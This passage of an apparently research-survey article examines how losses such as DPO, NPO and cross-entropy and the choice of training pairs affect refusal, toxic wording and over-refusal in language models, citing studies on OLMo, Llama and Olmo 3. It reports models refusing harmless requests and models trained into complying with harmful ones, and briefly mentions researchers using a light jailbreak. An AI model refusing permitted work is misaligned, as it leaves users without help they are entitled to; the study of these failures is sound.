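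With the unsafe answers, Lu and colleagues could also test whether over-refusal comes from refusals in the training data, as earlier work had suggested. The data for the earth mover's and unlikelihood losses paired toxic prompts only with harmful answers. If over-refusal required training on refusals, the models trained on this data shouldn't have developed it.

As training made the models safer, they refused more of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest. The researchers plotted this over-refusal against safety at several points in training, and the models trained on safe answers followed the same curve as the models trained on unsafe ones. The researchers conclude that safe answers to toxic instructions aren't the reason for over-refusal.

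That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the experiment shows only that over-refusal can develop without such answers. They could still cause it when they are present. The shared curve is stronger evidence, because it suggests that neither the loss nor the safety answers changed how much over-refusal came with a given level of safety. Perhaps because the prompts differed, the curve conflicts with the results of Nguyen and colleagues, where ORPO was safer than SFT and made fewer needless refusals.

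A loss that only makes unsafe answers less likely also doesn't determine what the model says instead. Lu and colleagues tried to reduce over-refusal by adding 3,335 harmless prompts that contained alarming words, each paired with a helpful answer. Llama 7B became less safe under both losses. When they raised λ to compensate, the model didn't regain its earlier safety and began to answer in languages other than English. Switching languages satisfies the penalty on English text, and neither loss has a term that rewards a sensible alternative to the unsafe answer.

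### DPO on toxic continuations

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of what DPO does to individual toxic words. It is now mostly of historical interest because it used GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, and later work has revised its explanation. But it measured word probabilities in ordinary text, which most safety studies don't.

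Lee and colleagues built 24,576 preference pairs from Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, GPT-2 wrote the chosen continuation normally and the rejected one while a classifier steered it toward toxic language. The data contained no requests for help and no refusals. After DPO on about 6,000 pairs, the average toxicity score on 1,199 especially provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

The researchers also took 295 prompts that GPT-2 had continued with one particular swear word and estimated the word's probability at each layer of the network. After DPO, the layers increased that probability far less. The original model continued "Holy" with the swear word, while the DPO model continued it with "cow" and ranked the swear word fourth. After "You are such a piece of", the swear word dropped from first place to third, behind "work" and "art". DPO changed the wording of these sentences even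 though they gave the model nothing to refuse, but the swear word remained among the five most likely continuations.

To explain this, Lee and colleagues looked at the network's neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state, scaled by how strongly the neuron activates, and some of these vectors make insults and swear words more likely. DPO barely changed the vectors, but many tiny changes in earlier layers shifted the internal state so that the neurons promoting toxic words activated less. When the researchers made seven of those neurons ten times as sensitive to their input, the toxicity score returned to 0.458. So a model can still be able to produce a word after DPO has made that word unlikely.

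In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) found that toxic neurons explain only a small part of DPO's reduction in toxicity. They ran DPO on GPT-2 medium and three newer models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. They then set the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their average activations after DPO, which reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction. The rest came from small shifts in neurons throughout the network. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved the internal state away from toxicity, while the others moved it toward toxicity.

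Both groups suggest that the changes are small and spread out because DPO penalizes drift from the reference model. If so, the loss causes the pattern, but neither group trained with another loss to check.

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, trained models on Lee and colleagues' pairs of toxic and non-toxic text, using DPO, NPO and a loss of their own, REPO. REPO keeps the model's predictions on the non-toxic text close to the original model's. It also trains a small classifier to detect from the internal state at each token whether the text is toxic, and trains the model to make that impossible.

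On the sample text, REPO mainly changed the later layers, and within those layers, mainly the toxic tokens. DPO and NPO made smaller changes spread over more tokens and layers. The location of the change therefore depends on the loss, even when the pairs are the same. The loss also affected the amount of suppression in Gemma-2B, whose toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts fell from 0.486 to 0.244 with DPO and 0.215 with REPO, but only to 0.439 with NPO. For GPT-2 medium, the three losses gave similar scores, between 0.206 and 0.230.

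In GPT-2 small, REPO raised the perplexity of the toxic continuations from 18.1 to 70.8, which makes each token about a quarter as likely on average. It hardly changed the perplexity of the non-toxic continuations. Because perplexity is averaged over whole passages, these figures don't show how much of the fall in likelihood comes from the offensive words themselves.

As a check, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues trained GPT-2 small with cross-entropy on the non-toxic continuations alone. Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts fell only from 0.512 to 0.445, while REPO lowered it to 0.191. A likely explanation is that GPT-2 seldom swears after a sentence from Wikipedia, and cross-entropy barely lowers the probability of words that are already unlikely. Plain cross-entropy might have worked much better on polite continuations of sentences where the model would normally swear, but this experiment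 didn't include any.

### The contrast with training on refusals

The choice of loss can determine whether a model trained on the same text learns to write toxic words or to avoid them, and it affects how far the penalty spreads to synonyms and harmless text. However, the largest differences come from comparisons with cross-entropy on the toxic text, which no developer would choose to make a model safer. Losses that don't reward unsafe text often differ much less from each other, especially when there are plenty of examples.

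SFT on refusals resembles the masked variant of SLUNG. A slur in a harmful request stays in the context, but the loss covers only the answer, so training doesn't directly change the slur's probability. The model learns what to write after such a request, and any change in how likely it is to use the slur in a news story or a novel has to come through shared parameters. DPO on toxic continuations does change the word's probability directly, so the model can learn to complete the same sentence with a different word.

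Penalties on unsafe text can also lower the probability that a model complies, since Lu and colleagues' models learned to refuse without any examples of refusing a toxic request.

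## Same loss, different data

Changing the examples while keeping the loss fixed can reverse the effect of training. DPO on pairs meant to strengthen refusal has made models refuse less, while DPO on a small selection of the same pairs made them refuse more.

### Preferring one word to another

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied likelihood displacement, which is a fall in the probability of the chosen answer. They used the smallest case they could build. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. After a short round of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of tokens, and repeated this with ten prompts. The table shows the largest average fall in the chosen token's probability during training.

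| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Contrary words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | |
| | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | |
| | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | |
| | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When "Yes" competed with "No", the tokens that gained probability were other forms of "yes", such as "yes" in lower case or with a space in front. This is harmless here, but it could mislead anyone measuring suppression, because a slur also has several spellings in a model's vocabulary, and one of them could lose most of its probability to another.

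When the chosen and rejected words had similar meanings, probability often moved to a word with the opposite meaning. This couldn't happen in the four-word example with free logits, but it can when all the logits depend on the shared vector h and a preference step moves h in the direction w(chosen) − w(rejected).

Suppose each word's output vector is a single number measuring agreement, with +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves h by −1 − (−2) = +1, towards agreement. A step of that size changes the three logits by +1, −1 and −2. If the probabilities start at 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10, they end at 0.29, 0.68 and 0.03. "No" goes from 8.5 times as likely as "Never" to 23 times as likely, so the DPO loss falls as intended. But "No" has become less likely, and "Yes" is almost six times as likely as before.

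Razin and colleagues prove a general version for single tokens. The chosen token's log-probability falls faster the larger this quantity is:

w(chosen) · w(rejected) + sum of p_i × w_i · ( w(chosen) − w(rejected) ) over all other tokens

The first part measures how similar the two tokens' vectors are. The second is large when the vectors of already likely tokens point in the direction of the step, so that those tokens gain more than the chosen token does. The proof covers a family of preference losses, and the experiments gave similar results with another of them, identity preference optimization (IPO).

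### A similarity score for whole answers

For longer answers, the vectors h matter as well. Let H⁺ be the sum of the vectors that the model computes before each token of the chosen answer, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected answer. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

The first term is large when the model represents the two answers similarly. The second subtracts the chosen answer's similarity to itself. A higher score means that lowering the rejected answer's probability is more likely to lower the chosen answer's too. The derivation assumes that training can move each hidden vector independently. It also replaces a set of varying coefficients with 1, since most of them were found to be positive. Because the score uses the model's own vectors, two answers can be easy for one model to tell apart and nearly identical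 for another.

They tested the score by ranking the pairs in UltraFeedback and running DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher the group's score, the more probability the chosen answers lost. In the groups with low scores, the chosen answers gained probability under the same loss. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other nor a comparison of only the last hidden vectors predicted whether the chosen answers would lose probability.

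The safety experiment began with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers from each model to every training prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled which answers were refusals. If only one answer in a pair was a refusal, it became the chosen answer. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals.

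After DPO on these pairs, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on prompts the models hadn't trained on. As with "No" and "Never", teaching the models to prefer one refusal to another made the opposite response, compliance, more likely. The refusal rate fell whether the models trained only on pairs of refusals or only on pairs of compliant answers.

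The researchers then kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, after adjusting for length because a long rejected answer tends to raise the score. Most of these pairs contained one refusal and one compliant answer. DPO on this set made both models refuse more than they had at the start. Less training wouldn't explain this rise, though it could explain why the refusal rate stopped falling. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more brought the problem back.

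Changing the loss also helped. When Razin and colleagues added a cross-entropy term for the chosen answer and kept all the pairs, the refusal rate rose instead of falling, though less than it did with filtering. So this failure can happen with the DPO loss, but whether it does depends on the pairs. The experiments measured refusals, not wording.

Later papers disagree about the cause of displacement. *Suan* (2026) describes it as a structural artifact of the gradients that DPO and its relatives share. A strong version of that claim is hard to reconcile with the pairs with low CHES scores, whose chosen answers became more likely under the same kind of gradient. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) attributes displacement to the combination of a fixed DPO-style loss and pairs whose preference is weak or ambiguous, which fits the evidence better. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found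 that the average log-probability of chosen answers also fell on a separate test set, so displacement isn't limited to the training pairs.

Filtering can also hurt performance outside safety training. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found that a Llama-3-8B model trained on half of the UltraFeedback pairs, selected by CHES score, did worse than one trained on 90% of them. The paper proposes keeping the difficult pairs and training on them differently. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) also keep the pairs but adjust how strongly the loss acts on each answer, according to how well the model seems to understand it. They report better safety than with existing methods. With such a loss, the data help set the gradient's weights, which makes it even harder to separate the effect of the loss from that of the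 data.

### Pairs that taught OLMo 2 to comply

Razin and colleagues built their pairs for the experiment, but Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) traced a similar failure in the released model OLMo 2 7B to preference data its developers had used to train it.

The model refused every time it was asked to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, both after SFT and after DPO. When the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)", the SFT model still refused every time, but the DPO model complied in 95% of attempts. Xiao and Aranguri found the same pattern, though sometimes weaker, in 120 prompts from real conversations that combined a harmful request with an instruction about length, tone or format. They sampled 100 answers to each prompt and had GPT-5-mini judge them.

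To find the training pairs responsible, the researchers used 150 other prompts on which only the DPO model complied. For each prompt, they fed both models' answers through the SFT model, averaged its internal activations over each answer, and took the difference between the two averages. The mean of these differences gave a direction associated with compliance. They then calculated the same difference for every training pair, chosen answer minus rejected answer, and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences matched that direction.

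Some pairs near the top had a chosen answer that complied with a crude or explicit request and a rejected answer that refused. The requests included a poem mocking a public figure's appearance and comic stories with explicit sexual descriptions. On these pairs, DPO directly raised the probability of text that safety training is supposed to suppress.

According to *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the dataset's 378,341 pairs were labeled automatically. A pool of 20 language models produced the answers, and GPT-4o graded them. The best answer became the chosen one, and the rejected answer was picked at random from the rest. A grader that rewards following detailed instructions could easily score a vivid insult above a refusal.

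Xiao and Aranguri changed the pairs in three ways and repeated DPO from the same SFT checkpoint each time.

| Change to the DPO data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with answers from four of the 20 models | 84% |

These reductions are relative to a model retrained on all the data. After the 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the dataset, were removed, the model still gave 37% as many harmful answers as that baseline. Swapping is the most informative of the three changes because it changed only the labels and kept the loss, the starting model and the text the same. Swapping slightly lowered scores on school mathematics, and both swapping and removing pairs slightly increased over-refusal.

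The figure for removing four models is harder to interpret. Xiao and Aranguri picked the models in four ways and got a different set each time, so the result doesn't identify four models as clearly responsible.

Some of the lowest-ranked pairs in the dataset favoured the opposite behaviour, because their chosen answer was a refusal to write hyperbolic insults or an explicit story. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a study of how a later model, Olmo-3-7B, changes during training, points out that tracing a behaviour to its most influential pairs doesn't explain why the opposing pairs failed to prevent it. There may have been too few of them, or the model may have learned a general habit of following instructions from thousands of harmless pairs, which the explicit pairs then extended to harmful requests. Retraining shows that the highest-ranked pairs made a large difference, but they may not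 have done so on their own.

### A wide margin and no refusals

With other pairs, DPO can score well on its own training metric without changing the model's behaviour. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three failed attempts to make a small Brazilian-Portuguese model refuse harmful requests. The first used pairs from an existing dataset, and the third used about 28,400 ready-made pairs of harmless and harmful answers plus a second public dataset. Neither made the model safer.

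The second attempt paired a good refusal with a harmful answer the model had written itself. In the longer of two training runs, the margin between chosen and rejected answers reached 1.03. The model ranked nearly every pair correctly, but it refused none of the 16 harmful test requests.

Menezes and colleagues call this margin perfect, but a DPO margin has no upper limit. If they report it in the usual way, the margin is β times the log-probability gap between chosen and rejected answers, measured against the reference model. With β = 0.1, a margin of 1.03 means the gap grew by 10.3. The chosen answers account for 8.5 of this, so refusals became about 4,900 times more likely and harmful answers only about six times less likely, which is the reverse of likelihood displacement.

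A whole refusal can become thousands of times more likely and still almost never appear. For example, a probability of one in a billion might rise to only about one in 200,000. Much of the gain could also come from later words in the refusal, which matter only if the model starts to refuse. The loss could still change the model, since its weight was about half of what it had been at the start, so a longer run or a higher learning rate might have worked.

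The researchers then switched to SFT on refusals, mixed with helpful answers to harmless requests and general instruction data. They mixed their first large set of refusals with too little general data, and the model refused half of the harmless test prompts. To measure the effect of the mixture, they held the counts at 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers and trained six models with different shares of general data. The table shows five of them.

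| Share of general data | Harmful requests refused, of 16 | Harmless requests refused, of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 11 |
| 30% | 16 | 5 |
| 40% | 15 | 3 |
| 50% | 14 | 2 |
| 60% | 15 | 4 |

More general data reduced over-refusal considerably, with little or no loss of safety. Menezes and colleagues put the best share at 40% to 50%. The drop from 11 needless refusals to two is large enough to take seriously, but the rise from two to four could easily be chance, especially with one training run per mixture. The total number of training examples also rose with the share of general data, from about 2,000 at 10% to about 4,500 at 60%.

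The released version used 48.3% general data. In a larger test, it refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests, compared with roughly 1% to 3% before safety training. It also refused 9.2% of 184 harmless requests. The project shows how much the balance of examples matters under cross-entropy. Three attempts with DPO had failed before this one succeeded, but the SFT set had different refusals, many more kinds of example and a separate process of trial and error, so the project isn't a controlled comparison of the two losses.

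### What the refusal says

The wording of the safe answers matters too. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) compared stock refusals with answers that explain why the particular request is harmful. They suspected that a model learns a stock refusal as a string with little connection to the meaning of the request.

In one test, models were trained to answer harmful prompts with either a fixed refusal or a fixed sentence unrelated to safety. The models learned both almost perfectly within about 100 steps, on both the training prompts and new harmful prompts. So learning to say "Sorry, I cannot help with that" looked much like learning any other fixed reply.

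The gradients followed the same pattern. On four harmful prompts, the gradient on the model's output layer had a length of 58.6 when the target was a fixed refusal, 54.4 when it was an arbitrary fixed string, and only 7.3 when it was an answer written for each prompt. The prompt-specific answers resembled text the model might have written anyway, so the cross-entropy loss produced a smaller gradient.

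For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained three base models on 9,000 harmless examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with different kinds of safe answer. To get the prompt-specific answers, they asked an instruction-tuned model to analyze how and why each request was harmful, using a light jailbreak where needed to prevent a stock refusal. They then trained the models further on 10,000 harmless instructions to see how much of the safety remained. The table shows the share of harmful answers on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

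| Base model | Safe answers in training | After safety SFT | After further harmless SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Stock refusals | 49.3% | 74.8% |
| | Instruction-tuned model's usual answers | 46.5% | 63.8% |
| | Prompt-specific explanations | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Stock refusals | 23.9% | 86.5% |
| | Instruction-tuned model's usual answers | 18.3% | 73.2% |
| | Prompt-specific explanations | 10.5% | 70.1% |
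| Llama-3-8B | Stock refusals | 41.9% | 79.8% |
| | Instruction-tuned model's usual answers | 37.7% | 68.7% |
| | Prompt-specific explanations | 35.1% | 60.6% |

Prompt-specific explanations gave the lowest rates of harmful answers in all three models at both stages, but they didn't always make safety more durable. During further training, Qwen's share of harmful answers rose by 30 points with explanations and by 26 with stock refusals. Qwen still ended up safer with explanations only because it started with a lower share. Llama's share rose less with explanations, by 26 points instead of 38.

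Other judges found smaller differences. In the Llama experiment, 20.8% of answers contained usable harmful detail after training on explanations, compared with 23.5% after stock refusals and 27.5% for an uncensored model. The explanations also differ from stock refusals in length as well as in content, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their gradient measurements can't separate these effects. (Putting harmful beginnings before stock refusals, which helped an existing chat model in the earlier experiments, made the Qwen and Llama base models less safe here.)

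The same idea had mixed results with DPO. Zhang and colleagues compared the original pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF with new pairs sampled from the model itself, in which the chosen answers were safe and informative. With the new pairs, the rate of harmful answers fell from 66.3% to 58.1% for an Alpaca model and from 7.6% to 3.5% for Vicuna. Mistral's rate was close to zero with either set. The starting model affected the rate far more than the pairs did.

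These experiments didn't measure the probability of forbidden words, and stock refusals might well affect it differently from explanations. Unlike a stock refusal, an explanation of why a racist joke is harmful has to discuss racism and may repeat some of the joke's language, so training on it with cross-entropy would make those words more likely in that context. A model could therefore become safer even as it becomes slightly more likely to use sensitive words.

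### Harmless words that trigger refusals

Most words in a harmful prompt are harmless, and SFT on refusals doesn't mark which ones made the request harmful. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that this causes much over-refusal. In their example, a user asks for help creating a fake testimonial video. The refusal in the training data follows "Can you help me" and "create a video" as well as "fake", so the model may learn to refuse after those harmless phrases too.

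In one test, GPT-4o removed the harmful intent from each training prompt and kept the rest. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open one legally and retrieve them. Before safety training, an uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these rewritten prompts. After supervised fine-tuning on refusals mixed with ordinary harmless instructions, it refused 71.4%.

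They also rewrote the prompts to be progressively less like the originals. In the most distant version, they removed the filing cabinet and kept only a request to obtain documents safely from an office. The model refused 45.4% of these prompts. Similarity to the training prompts therefore explains part of the over-refusal, but the model still refused often enough to suggest a general tendency to refuse, like the one Nguyen and colleagues found in their ORPO model.

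The remedy was to use the cleaned-up prompts as harmless training examples, each with a helpful answer. Xue and colleagues compared 248 of these with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, keeping the refusals the same. The table shows the results for SFT on the uncensored Llama 3.

| Test | Before training | With 22,000 Alpaca examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, everyday requests (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
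| Refusals, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Refusals, database queries (SQL-1k) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Refusals, alarming but harmless requests (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Attack success (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal but slightly reduced safety. Every refusal rate in this experiment stayed above the original rate, although Xue and colleagues write that their method brought refusals below it. The matched examples also had to be close to the harmful prompts. When the researchers trained on the more distant rewrites instead, refusals of everyday requests rose from 21.1% to 60.3%.

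The Alpaca results are suspiciously bad, because a model trained on 22,000 helpful answers shouldn't refuse nearly every school mathematics problem. The loss has a setting for how much weight the refusals receive, and the Alpaca examples may have counted for too little. If so, part of the advantage of the matched examples comes from how the two datasets were weighted.

The loss also mattered. When Xue and colleagues replaced SFT with reinforcement learning that used a rule-based reward, the model refused no mathematics problems with either set of harmless data. But it still refused 98.5% of the OR-Bench prompts with Alpaca data and 57.1% with the matched examples. Changing the loss stopped the model from refusing requests that were far from the harmful prompts, but how often it refused requests that resembled them still depended on the harmless data.

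Meta's developers had already varied the amount of safety data while training Llama 2 in 2023. More safety data made the model safer, but also more likely to refuse harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. The newer experiments also show that a few hundred well-chosen harmless examples can do more than thousands of generic ones.

This kind of over-refusal can look like word suppression. Xue and colleagues point out that words such as "inject", "drop" and "execute" are warning signs in a safety dataset but routine in database work. A model that refuses a prompt because it contains "inject" will rarely write "inject" in its answer, even if training hasn't changed the word's probability in ordinary text.

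### Training a model on its own answers

Harmless data can also undo safety training. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) asked whether the content of such data causes this or whether any further fine-tuning would. They used two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, each with 14,624 question-answer pairs, none about safety. SFT on either made Llama-3.2-1B comply with many more harmful requests.

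A control experiment kept the questions but replaced the answers with ones that Llama-3.2-1B had generated itself. The same model then went through the same SFT, with the same weight compression and update method and five training runs per dataset. It lost much less of its safety than it had with the original answers. When trained on its own answers to the Dolly questions, it was slightly safer than the original model after one pass through the data and slightly less safe after several.

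Fraser and colleagues conclude that new content causes most of the damage and the mechanics of fine-tuning cause little. They describe the replaced answers as human-written, which is true of Dolly, but an OpenAI model wrote the answers in Alpaca. Both sets of answers came from another writer, so the damage doesn't depend on that writer being human.

The control also changes the size of the updates. Cross-entropy changes each logit in proportion to y_i − p_i. If the model draws token i with probability p_i, then y_i averages p_i over many draws, so the average change is zero. When a model starts training on random samples of its own text, the updates from different examples therefore largely cancel. The control shows that running the training procedure isn't enough to remove safety, but it can't identify which feature of the outside answers removes it, because any unfamiliar text would move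 the weights further than the model's own text does.

The same paper also measured wording separately from compliance, which few safety studies do. It used Perspective API, Google's moderation tool, to score the toxicity of the models' compliant answers to hate-speech requests. After SFT on Dolly, Mistral-7B's compliant answers became more toxic on average, and the most toxic ones became much more toxic. Llama-3.2-1B also complied more often after the same training, but the toxicity of its compliant answers hardly changed. In one case, it answered a request for political insults with a mild remark about the economy, which the judge still counted as compliance.

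P(comply) rose in both models, but the wording of compliant answers changed clearly in only one. Both were trained with the same loss and examples, so the difference must come from the models themselves, including what each had learned before this training.

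## Released models compared stage by stage

Some developers publish the model they saved after each stage of training, along with the data for that stage. Anyone can then test the saved models in order and find out at which stage the model changed. *Olmo 3* describes a release with three lines of models that start from the same base model: Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering; Instruct, which answers directly; and RL-Zero, which goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

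### What a drop at one stage can mean

Suppose a researcher runs the same forced continuation on every checkpoint and finds that a slur lost most of its probability during the DPO stage. Reinforcement learning came later, so it can't have caused that drop. But the DPO loss wasn't necessarily the cause either, because the DPO stage also introduced new text and started from a model that SFT had already changed. SFT on the chosen answers, from the same starting model, might have lowered the slur's probability just as much. Released checkpoints can't show whether it would have, because each model line includes only the run its developers kept.

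Which run the developers keep also matters. At the SFT and DPO stages, the Olmo developers trained several versions with different learning rates, and for DPO they also varied the amount of data. They chose among these versions using benchmark scores and their own impressions of sample answers. The SFT checkpoint of the 32B Think model is a weighted average of two runs. The developers also modified the DPO loss from the first section by dividing each answer's log-probability ratio by the answer's length.

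### Where Olmo 3 lost its diversity

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used these checkpoints to test whether the training method or the training data makes a model's answers alike. They compared 13 models with 7 billion parameters each: the base model, three checkpoints each from Think and Instruct, and six versions of RL-Zero. The 15 tasks included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions about values. Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt.

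The main measure was semantic diversity. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and the score is the average cosine distance between pairs of answers to the same prompt. The score is zero when all the vectors point in the same direction. The table shows how much the score changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's score, averaged over the 15 tasks.

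| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity came at SFT, whereas a large part of Instruct's came at DPO. Both lines went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in the same order, so the sequence of loss functions can't explain the difference. Karouzos and colleagues point to the SFT data. Think trained on about 2.3 million answers from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct trained on a similar number from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. Under cross-entropy, training on examples from two similar models should produce a narrow range of answers.

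The Instruct row doesn't show that the developers started Instruct from Think's SFT checkpoint rather than from the base model. Diversity fell to 38% of the base value during Think's SFT, then rose to 62% after further SFT on the Instruct data. Both stages used cross-entropy loss, so their opposite effects are the best evidence in the study that the data matter.

This evidence is still observational. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that the recovery may partly come from further training on any new data, given how uniform the model's answers had become. The two rounds of SFT also differed. According to *Olmo 3*, the Think round processed 45.4 billion tokens, while the Instruct round processed 3.4 billion at a somewhat higher learning rate.

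### Why DPO removed more from Instruct

DPO lowered Instruct's diversity by 23 points and Think's by only 4. Karouzos and colleagues explain that Think had already lost most of its diversity before DPO, so there was little left to remove. But DPO removed about 37% of Instruct's remaining diversity and only about 11% of Think's, so Think's lower starting point can't be the whole explanation.

They add that when a model's answers are very uniform, the chosen and rejected answers are both close to what it would write anyway, so the gradients are small. That would make sense if Olmo had written the pairs. But in most pairs, one answer came from a large Qwen model and the other from a small one, and making Olmo's answers more uniform doesn't make those two answers more alike.

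The training settings in *Olmo 3* suggest a simpler explanation. DPO may have changed Instruct more than Think because it used a higher learning rate and more pairs. For the 7B models, the learning rate was 0.000001 for Instruct, 12.5 times the 0.00000008 used for Think. Instruct also trained on 260,000 pairs, compared with 150,000 for Think. With the same batch size and the same schedule for lowering the learning rate, the learning rates summed over all steps come to about 22 times as much for Instruct. This explanation involves neither the type of loss nor the content of the pairs, and a stage-by-stage comparison can't rule it out.

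Reinforcement learning had small effects, raising diversity by 4 points in Think and lowering it by 5 in Instruct. The RL-Zero models, which apply the same general method directly to the base model, kept 93% of its diversity, so reinforcement learning probably did not cause most of the loss in the other lines. But the RL-Zero models are also much less capable, solving between 50% and 61% of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

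Some loss of diversity comes from getting fewer answers wrong, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, 83% of the drop remained. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% remained, so nearly all the lost diversity there came from making fewer mistakes. A safety-trained model that stops giving harmful answers would lose diversity in the same way, and a single diversity score couldn't distinguish that from a loss of diversity across all its answers.

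Diversity fell differently in Think and Instruct but ended at similar levels. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine when and how sharply diversity falls, but not how far. They expect that raising the final level would take a different algorithm. If so, the loss would also have an important role. But two final values are weak evidence for a common limit, especially since both lines include Think's SFT stage and share many prompts.

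The researchers also ruled out the possibility that Think's answers were more alike because it writes out its reasoning, which Instruct doesn't do. When they gave Think an empty reasoning section and made it answer at once, its accuracy on school mathematics fell by 18 points, but the diversity of its answers hardly changed on most tasks.

### Why diversity says little about particular words

Low diversity doesn't mean polite answers, since a model that answered every prompt with the same insult would have no diversity. Wording can even become more varied while meaning becomes less varied. In story writing, semantic diversity fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in Think, while the study's measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Some of the phrasing that post-training added could in principle be crude.

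The sampling settings also hide rare words. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which divides every logit by 0.6 before the softmax. A word that was 1/50 as likely as the leading word becomes about 1/680 as likely. They also excluded the least likely tokens at each step, which together held roughly 5% of the probability. A slur could therefore lose 99% of its probability without changing any of the 16 answers, because it would not have appeared in them anyway.

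### Safety after each stage

The developers of Olmo 3 also tested safety after each stage. Higher scores in this table are better.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |
| Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Instruct 32B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

The Instruct and Think lines differ from each other much more than any line changes after SFT. At 7B, Instruct is nearly 24 points ahead of Think after SFT, although the safety prompts for both came from the same three datasets. These prompts made up about 4% of the Think examples and 5% of the Instruct examples. DeepSeek-R1 wrote Think's answers to them, while the Instruct data drew on other writers. Both lines used cross-entropy loss, so the difference could come from the answers, the extra round of SFT or the reasoning format.

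DPO changed the scores by between −3.2 and +1.9 points. If a preference loss strongly suppressed forbidden words regardless of the data, the scores should have risen more. But the Olmo pairs don't test this well, because the developers didn't check whether the rejected answers were harmful. Many of the safety pairs may therefore contrast two refusals, and Razin and colleagues found that DPO on such pairs can make a model refuse less. The data attribution study of OLMo 2 also suggests that the DPO pairs used to train a released model can teach it to comply.

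The biggest change after SFT came from longer training. The developers continued reinforcement learning on the 32B Think model from 750 to 2,300 steps, using the same loss and data, and the safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. The data has no separate safety category. It covers mathematics, code, formatting instructions and general chat, although some of the chat prompts came from an earlier model's SFT data and may have included harmful requests. A judge model scored the chat answers for quality, so it may have rewarded careful ones. Someone comparing two losses after different amounts of training could easily mistake an effect this large for an effect of the loss.

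*Olmo 3* also describes experiments in which the developers added or removed the safety data. The published results cover general skills but not safety, so they don't show how much of the models' safety came from this data. Leaving the safety prompts out of DPO lowered the score on everyday instructions from 45.4 to 35.4, so these prompts seem to have affected more than refusals.

### A second measurement, including the base model

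The developers' safety scores start after SFT, so they don't show what SFT changed. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve of the 7B checkpoints, including the base model. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether each final answer gave substantial help with a harmful request. The table shows the percentage of answers that did on the safety benchmarks SORRY-Bench and AILuminate.

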